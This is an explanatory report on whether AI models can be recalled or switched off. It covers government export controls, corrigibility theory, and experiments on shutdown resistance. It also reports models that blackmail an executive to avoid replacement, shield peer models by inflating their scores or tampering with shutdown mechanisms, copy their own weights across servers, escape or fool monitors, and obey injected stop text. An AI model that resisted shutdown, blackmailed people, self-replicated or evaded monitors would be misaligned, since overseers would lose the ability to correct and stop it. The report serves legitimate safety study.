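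Some critics suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In late August a federal judge found that label illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but her ruling did not cover the Commerce Department's letter. The government also seems to have had wider security concerns, since it reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group, although this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

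On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. According to Rasser, its complaint relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge had ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export, so the department could try the same method again. Several bills would give the government clearer powers.

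### What customers lost

Legion said the order had cut off its software developers in Canada and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It argued that the field moves so fast that it could never recover the ground it lost during a suspension. Legion made these claims as a litigant, and it could still use Anthropic's older models. But it had built its product around Anthropic's tools, and its American staff also lost Fable 5, although the order did not require this.

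The disruption depended heavily on how a customer had set up its software. Cosmic said its customers needed to do nothing. At Netlify, requests that named Fable 5 failed. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that sessions already under way broke off with errors, but does not say how many.

Foreign governments had less room to adapt. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had told US security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The government then made Anthropic do much the same to those allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation that relies on others for technology "can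 be unplugged overnight".

### The switches companies say they have

In September 2026 the BBC asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, whether the company could switch off its AI systems. *Anthropic's Jack Clark* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said most laboratories have ways to do so and that Anthropic has systems in place. Clark then asked whether the law should require a kill switch and whether it should be "verifiable by a third party". *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* (Rai) reports him saying that society might eventually want to "pass rules" on this.

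Clark gave no details of how Anthropic's systems work, how quickly they act or who can use them. Most leading laboratories have no public, tested plan for an agent that goes beyond its task, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. OpenAI has disclosed more than most, but only after the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic has concentrated on detecting sabotage rather than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay a risky action and alert a person. A risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks on all ten tries, and caught only eight of the 40 on every try. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so real sabotage might be easier or harder to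 spot.

An outside inspector could easily check part of a kill switch by asking a company to withdraw a named model at an unannounced hour, then sending test requests through the company's own service and every reseller until they all failed. Willison's script accidentally did roughly this through one route. Such a test would not show whether the model was still running for the company's own staff, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. To check internal use, an inspector would need a complete list of running copies, something OpenAI's responders seem to have lacked in July.

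## Whether an AI system will let itself be stopped

Switching off a model is easier if the model does nothing to prevent it. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it cut access at its own servers and the model had no chance to interfere. An agent can run commands, and some may affect the software meant to stop it. Researchers use the term "shutdown resistance" for any behaviour by which an AI system prevents or delays its own shutdown.

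### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to value its survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a version of this point by co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on is just as useful for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. "Goals" here describes how a system acts and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

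*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a mathematical version of the argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent can enter a room on its left or its right, or shut down permanently. Each room leads to further choices, while shutdown leads nowhere. If the agent could end up in any of five states, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, then it has a reason to stay on in four cases out of five.

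Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a later theorem for assuming that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned to stop on request might do so in unfamiliar situations. It may also have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that can outweigh its reason to stay on.

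In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues named the behaviour that developers would prefer "corrigibility". According to Thorstad's summary, a corrigible system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. This standard is stricter than obeying a stop command, because an agent that always stops when told to would still fail it by talking its operator out of giving the order.

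### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the coffee argument into a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. Switching off is worth 0.

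Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is better than switching off, worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because her veto replaces the −10 outcome with 0. The robot therefore gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the off switch alone.

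People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
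| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

In the last row, the human's decision is no better than a coin toss. The robot can't learn from it whether the action is good, so it has no reason to wait for her to decide.

The limit of 0.4 equals the robot's own estimate of the chance that its action is bad. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks its action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, should wait only if the human's error rate is below 1 − *p*. A robot that is 95% sure should override anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never errs, and does worse by waiting if she sometimes does.

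Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give an example where it seems right: a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident system would treat a competent adult the same way, so the researchers recommend building machines that remain suitably uncertain about what people want.

They model human error more realistically than a fixed rate would, by assuming that people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot holds, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine know different things, and giving them more information can make the machine defer either more or less.

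These refinements all keep the game's most convenient assumption, that the robot already aims to serve the human. If it had some other goal, her veto would give it no useful information and would only obstruct that goal.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He does not assume that developers can give a system the goals people want it to have. The last condition excludes agents that are safe only because they can't do anything useful.

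Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem" proves three theorems about agents whose choices meet some ordinary-looking conditions. An agent that prefers the shutdown button pressed, or prefers it unpressed, will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Agents that distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later. Patience is valuable in an agent that manages a long project, so making an agent more useful can also make it harder to stop.

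Thorstad replies that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing may turn out badly. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it helps only if the agent gives some weight to human wishes. Thornley thinks developers may fail to ensure that it does. Thorstad thinks a system that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

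*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, a remedy meant to work even for an agent with bad goals. For example, if an agent that cares only about making paperclips has two plans that both end with its shutdown on Tuesday, it picks the one that makes more paperclips. If one plan ends on Tuesday and the other on Friday, it has no preference, however many paperclips each would make, and it chooses at random. It would not give up a single paperclip to postpone its shutdown. Ordinary indifference would be too fragile, because an agent that rated the two plans exactly equal would switch to Friday as soon as that plan offered one more paperclip.

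Developers would train such an agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and by keeping it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. It then does best by choosing lengths at random. Thornley and his co-authors found that this works in simple simulated agents. One objection is that a trader could exploit such gaps in an agent's preferences through a series of swaps, until the agent had paid for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

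Reduced performance is a more serious problem. Thorstad describes a simulated game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more time. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the board. Thornley's agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, so on average it collects fewer. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one 1, it would average about 50. A real agent of this kind might neglect routine maintenance that it needed to finish a job. Thornley presents the method as a third line of defence if developers fail to align an agent with human wishes or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

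Another approach is to put a stop command above every other consideration. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that once a human has ordered a shutdown, blocking it never be the better option. An ordinary points system cannot guarantee this, because a task worth 1,001 points would outweigh a 1,000-point penalty for blocking. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward.

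### Models that got round a shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the most thorough early experiment. In more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, a model solved maths problems one at a time, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it received a warning that using the command again would shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

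According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the message said that shutdown took priority even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

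*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that some models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers would expect the opposite, because the system prompt is supposed to take priority over the user's message.

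A simple explanation for the resistance is that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, with no clear priority between them. A team at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the team also told the models how to comply. It stayed at zero when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied whenever the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

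These results are strong evidence against a general survival drive in those three models. They are weaker evidence about Grok 4, which resisted shutdown the most and which the DeepMind team did not test. Thorstad adds that the original experiment covered a single task with nothing harmful at stake, so it gives little support to predictions of catastrophe.

The coffee argument still holds after the DeepMind result, because it does not assume a survival drive. A model that gets round a shutdown to finish its maths behaves as the argument predicts. The follow-up shows that a clear instruction can outweigh the reason to stay on, at least in a simple task. But developers cannot foresee every conflict between a task and a stop order, and an agent that responds to an unclear instruction by sabotaging the off switch is a problem whatever its motive.

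### Simulated threats of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to fictional emails at a simulated company. A model could work out from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. According to Perez, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another version, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

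The emails gave the models both a motive and a means, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Perez cites a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the misbehaviour rate was about 16% when the motive was resisting shutdown, among the lowest of the motives tested, and 26% when it was avoiding effort.

Some models wrote about their own survival before they turned to blackmail, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that removing these statements made almost no difference to the final choice. The researchers collected 20 written chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models in the same scenario. They had each model rewrite the rest of its reasoning 100 times from each sentence, and compared the outcomes when the idea in that sentence did not reappear. Removing sentences in which the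 model formed its plan had more effect.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than causes. This is good evidence against taking a model's stated motive at face value, but it does not establish the actual cause. The four models also did not include Claude or Gemini, which had the highest rates in Anthropic's experiment.

Self-preservation also does not explain why some models protect others. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that models shielded other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive, for example by inflating the other models' test scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism.

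### Tests on current models

By late 2026 the models in those experiments were out of date. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on ordinary programming work. They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how each model responded. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repair tasks), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and developers' real sessions with coding agents. With six wordings of the request and ten places to insert it, they ran 63,000 trials across the seven models.

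A request to stop may come from an attacker, so the researchers let each model check a digital signature to confirm that its operator had sent the request. They counted a reply as non-compliant if the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or kept working. They had earlier run a smaller version without the signature check, and had also hidden fake stop requests in files and data that the agents read.

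| Model | Real sessions, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Fake requests obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
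| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

*The first three columns of figures give the share of genuine requests that the model did not obey.*

When the check was available, four of the seven models almost always agreed to stop. Qwen, an open-weight model that its developer cannot recall, did worst.

Without the check, models tended either to obey fake requests or to ignore genuine ones. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the fakes, so anyone who could slip text into its files could halt its work. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fakes but also nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. Perez describes a real case in which an agent obeyed too readily. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

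Every model except DeepSeek did better on Terminal-Bench with the signature check. But the same set-up also named the trusted operator and gave the models a clear way to say that they were stopping, so the signature may not explain all of the improvement. A simple, well-explained stop command may account for much of it, as it did in the DeepMind follow-up.

Models did not always comply with requests they knew were genuine. In the real developer sessions, about 61% of non-compliant replies came after the model had confirmed the signature. The most common reason given in those sessions was that the task came first, in about 26% of cases. Kimi received a warning that it had nearly used up its token budget and must stop immediately, but it hurried to apply a fix before the budget ran out. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, though few of the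 models that gave this reason had used the signature check. Some failures were trivial, such as the roughly 18% of non-compliant replies in real sessions in which the model accepted the request but chose the option to postpone.

These stated reasons mostly fit task completion and confusion about instructions, though the survival statements in the blackmail experiment show that a stated reason may prove little. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given to a model in its instructions. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

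A model might also comply because it recognises that it is being tested. The researchers had two other AI models estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored 0.95 or higher. The real developer sessions, with the stop request included, scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. Four models obeyed every request in those sessions, so they probably did not comply just because the setting was obviously artificial. They may still have noticed clues that the judging models missed.

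The low rates do not prove that models have improved since Palisade's experiment, because the tests measured different things. Palisade counted models that got around a shutdown, while *ShutdownMod* counted models that did not agree to one. *ShutdownMod* also blocked the commands that models proposed and gave them no way to prevent the shutdown request from arriving. By this measure, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score.

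Even a low rate of ignoring stop requests matters when many agents run at once. If the rate had been 0.3% in the Hugging Face incident, about four of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board would have kept working after a stop request. At Qwen's Terminal-Bench rate of 11.7%, about 140 would have.

### Rules for models and controls outside them

Companies have started to add rules about accepting shutdown to the documents that describe how their models should behave, including Microsoft's draft code, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Such a rule can prevent the confusion that the DeepMind team found, because it establishes in advance whether a task or a stop order takes priority.

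A written rule affects a model only if the developer trains the model on it or includes it in the model's instructions. Palisade's results show that instructions can fail. Thornley argues that training can fail too, because developers may reward the wrong behaviour, a model may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check which lesson it has learned.

Perez therefore argues that stopping an agent reliably requires controls that the agent cannot alter. Ordinary software carries out an agent's commands, so an operator can stop that software or revoke its passwords regardless of what the model writes. This protection depends on keeping the agent separate from the controls. That separation failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents created administrator accounts for themselves.

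### A system whose goal is to shut itself down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an earlier proposal to give an AI system the main goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. A weak system could not reach its off switch, so it would do the work. A system capable enough to escape its restrictions would switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

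The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other, with the off switch between them. Developers make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one just weak enough that a system with any capability they consider dangerous can escape it. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, for example, they can set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet in July could have ended their own runs that way if training had given them the goal of shutting down.

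An advantage of this plan is that nobody has to recognise the danger in time or be willing to switch off a profitable product. The off-switch game depends on a human who can judge the system and is willing to act on that judgement, and Conitzer doubts that developers can count on either.

He also raises serious objections to his own proposal. A system might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first make large changes to the world to ensure that its plan succeeds. If its training had taught it to complete every task, it might delay the shutdown to finish its second goal. A system that aims to be shut down would also have an incentive to behave dangerously, because people switch off systems that frighten them.

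The developers might defeat the safeguard. When a system shut itself down, they would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system. OpenAI's quick restart of its hacking tests in July makes this plausible. After enough rounds, the system might be dangerous before it could reach the switch. Conitzer also raises the possibility that the inner sandbox could hold for years, and that people might come to depend on the system for essential work before it found the off switch and used it.

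## Copies the developer cannot switch off

A shutdown order works best when the developer, or a company that resells its model, controls the machines the model runs on. A dangerous model or agent can get beyond that control in four ways. The developer may publish the weights, someone may steal them, an agent may copy itself to other machines, or an agent's software may start calling another company's model.

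| Way out | What a shutdown order could still reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Download sites, and companies that host the model for others | Copies on private machines |
| Stolen weights | The developer's own copies, and any cloud company that turns out to be hosting the thief's | A copy on the thief's own hardware |
| Self-copying agent | Copies on machines whose owners can find and clean them | Undiscovered copies, which can make more |
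| Switching models | The agent's access to the developer that received the order | The agent's software, notes and passwords, and every other company's models |

### Published weights

Nobody can take back weights once a developer has published them, and users can also remove the safeguards, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out. The institute's testers had little need to remove them from DeepSeek V4-Pro, because the model refused hacking tasks only occasionally and complied after they repeated the request a few times.

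A recall order would still have some effect, because the largest open models are too big for most people to run. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a September 2026 report by the software non-profit Mozilla. Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, so most people presumably use such a model through a hosting company, which could stop offering it. But a criminal group or a government with its own chips could keep a private copy, and those may be the users it is most important for a recall to reach.

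Open models also limit what recalling a closed model can achieve, because they soon match its capabilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to the true frontier is probably wider.

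Open models are further behind on hacking, the ability that worried the US government in June. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI later estimated a gap of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June under government controls that were later lifted. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, came out 145 days after the withdrawal, on 4 November. Even if the controls had stayed in place, anyone with enough chips could have run a model of similar general ability within five months. Recalling a leading closed model therefore delays access to similar abilities by a few months, perhaps somewhat longer for hacking.

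Those months are useful if people spend them fixing the weaknesses that the model can exploit. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get an unguarded equivalent. Some attackers may already have a capable enough model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

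### Stolen weights

A thief who takes a closed model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open model can, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. Shutting down the developer's service would cut off its paying customers but leave the stolen copy running. If investigators traced the copy to a commercial cloud, they could ask the cloud company to shut it down. If a foreign government stole the weights and ran them in its own data centre, no US or EU order could stop it.

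The developer's best chance to intervene comes before the copying is complete, and larger models take longer to copy. If a company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the systems that hold its weights, a thief would need 156 days to extract a model the size of Kimi K3 and 12 days to extract one of 119 gigabytes. Anthropic introduced a limit of this general kind in 2025, but it would not stop an employee who could carry the weights out on a disk.

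Stolen weights also lose their advantage quickly. If open models stay about three months behind in general ability, a thief who steals today's best model has roughly three months before others can download a comparable one, though that is still enough time for misuse that takes only a week.

### Agents that copy themselves

To survive being shut down by its developer, an agent would have to replicate itself outside the developer's control. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides this into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, finding money or computing power, and keeping the copies running out of human reach. AISI tested seven models on 20 types of task. For 15 of these types, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The same was true for nine types in their hardest form.

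The models were good at renting cloud servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed every attempt to fool an identity check, and struggled to get weights past realistic security or to set up lasting copies. AISI tested these skills separately and in simulation, so a model that passed every test might still have failed to combine the skills.

Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. An agent had to break into a web application, find a login for the machine behind it, copy a model and its software there, and get the copy to answer requests. The open Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

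| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
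| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Claude's rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. Each copy attacked the next target through a different flaw. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the opening prompt.

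Copies multiply only if each one produces, on average, more than one working successor before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines. At 6%, the rate Qwen3.5-122B reached on the third machine in a chain, it would have to attack about 17. A copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make and companies typically need days to notice an intruder, so time would not be the main obstacle.

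Finding suitable machines would be much harder outside a test. Palisade told the agents where to attack, gave each target one flaw that was easy to exploit and left out the defences a real company would have. Every target also had a graphics processor (GPU) powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly comparing such test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, still thinks the world is "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

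*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a 2026 paper by a Canadian-led team (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues), describes a partial way around the shortage of GPUs. The team built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, using an open model small enough to run on one GPU. The worm installed the model on infected machines that had a GPU. On weaker machines it installed only its control software, which sent queries to a GPU on another infected machine. The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them.

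No AI company could have cut this worm off, because it never used a company's service. Patching one flaw would not have stopped it either, since it looked for a different way into each machine. It read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. But the researchers had filled the network with common weaknesses, and they didn't report any tests on a network with active defenders. They also gave the worm no means of hiding, which makes it less dangerous than one a criminal might build.

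Both experiments tested whether the software could spread, and in both, people told it to. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took steps to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. An AI worm that a criminal releases on purpose therefore seems the more immediate danger.

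*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The review covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and nearly all the models Palisade tested came out later, so its rating need not contradict the new results. Its criticism that laboratory results may not carry over to real networks also applies to the newer experiments.

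Companies have meanwhile given self-copying less weight in their safety frameworks. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but demoted it in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company could find powerful chips without breaking into anyone else's servers. METR examined this danger in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

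METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible" within months.

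METR was mainly thinking of agents that try to finish a difficult task, or to appear to have finished it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both overstepped their permissions and acted deceptively. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Most of the cases come from public reports, so worse ones may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

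METR also tested the defences by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors can read a model's written reasoning and would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had been able to read comparable notes. That argument became weaker in December, when AISI found that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning.

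The Hugging Face break-in two months later fits both of METR's conclusions. OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody had authorised, but OpenAI could shut them down once it tried. OpenAI owned or rented the machines, so it didn't need anyone else's permission. METR's reassurance about a determined shutdown does not cover copies spread across other people's servers.

### Agents that change models

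An agent can move to another model much more easily than it can copy weights. Cosmic's agents switched models when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the software around the model may be only 20 or 30 lines long. If OpenAI cut him off, he said, he could switch to Anthropic, then to a model hosted by Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally to a Chinese one.

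An order to one developer would therefore interrupt such an agent for only a few seconds. Stopping it for longer would require every company that offers a capable model to recognise the agent and refuse it, even if it opened a new account under another name. The agent could then switch to a somewhat less capable open model. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model on a general index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below.

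Shutting down the machine that runs the agent's software would stop the agent, whatever model it used, as long as someone could find the machine and no other copy of the software existed.

### Stopping an agent someone else runs

A website's owner usually cannot tell who operates a visiting agent or which model it uses, but does control what the agent reads there. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a web page could make a harmful agent stop. Their benchmark, KillBench, has 550 malicious requests in eight areas, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. They placed the text on the second page each agent visited and counted how often the agent stopped there immediately, excluding agents that had already refused the task.

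They compared four kinds of text across several types of agent:

| Text on the page | Average share of agents stopped | Harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard: text that an AI drafted to persuade the agent that its task is illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A direct order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning citing computer-crime laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
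| A string of characters found by mathematical search | 3.7% | 48.4% |

AutoGuard's best result was a 98.1% success rate, against an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could see images. But an operator who expects a page to contain orders to halt can give the agent a standing instruction to ignore them. With that instruction, AutoGuard's success rate fell to 16.4% and the direct order's to 7.7%.

Even these rates overstate how often the text would stop a real agent, because Lee and colleagues made sure that their agents saw it. A real agent might never open the page, or its software might remove the text. The researchers tested each combination only once and did not check whether the agents that carried on caused harm. A stopped agent can also start again, because the text does not change its software or model.

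Blocking harmless agents may be the bigger obstacle. A shop that put AutoGuard on every page would turn away most of the agents that customers had sent to buy something. Lee and colleagues suggest using such text only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment or bulk-download pages.

These texts also conflict with ordinary security because they work the same way as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. Developers are trying to make agents ignore such instructions, and the more they succeed, the less effective an outsider's plea to stop will be. An agent that checks who sent a stop order, as in the *ShutdownMod* experiments, would have good reason to ignore one on a stranger's web page.

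### Whether only closing the internet would work

Nguyen told USA Today that the only way to guarantee a kill switch was to shut down the whole internet. He is right that no company or government could be certain of finding every copy of a few lines of software. But shutting down the internet would not guarantee a kill switch either, because a machine with power can keep running a model it has already stored, and the copies could resume contact once the connection returned.

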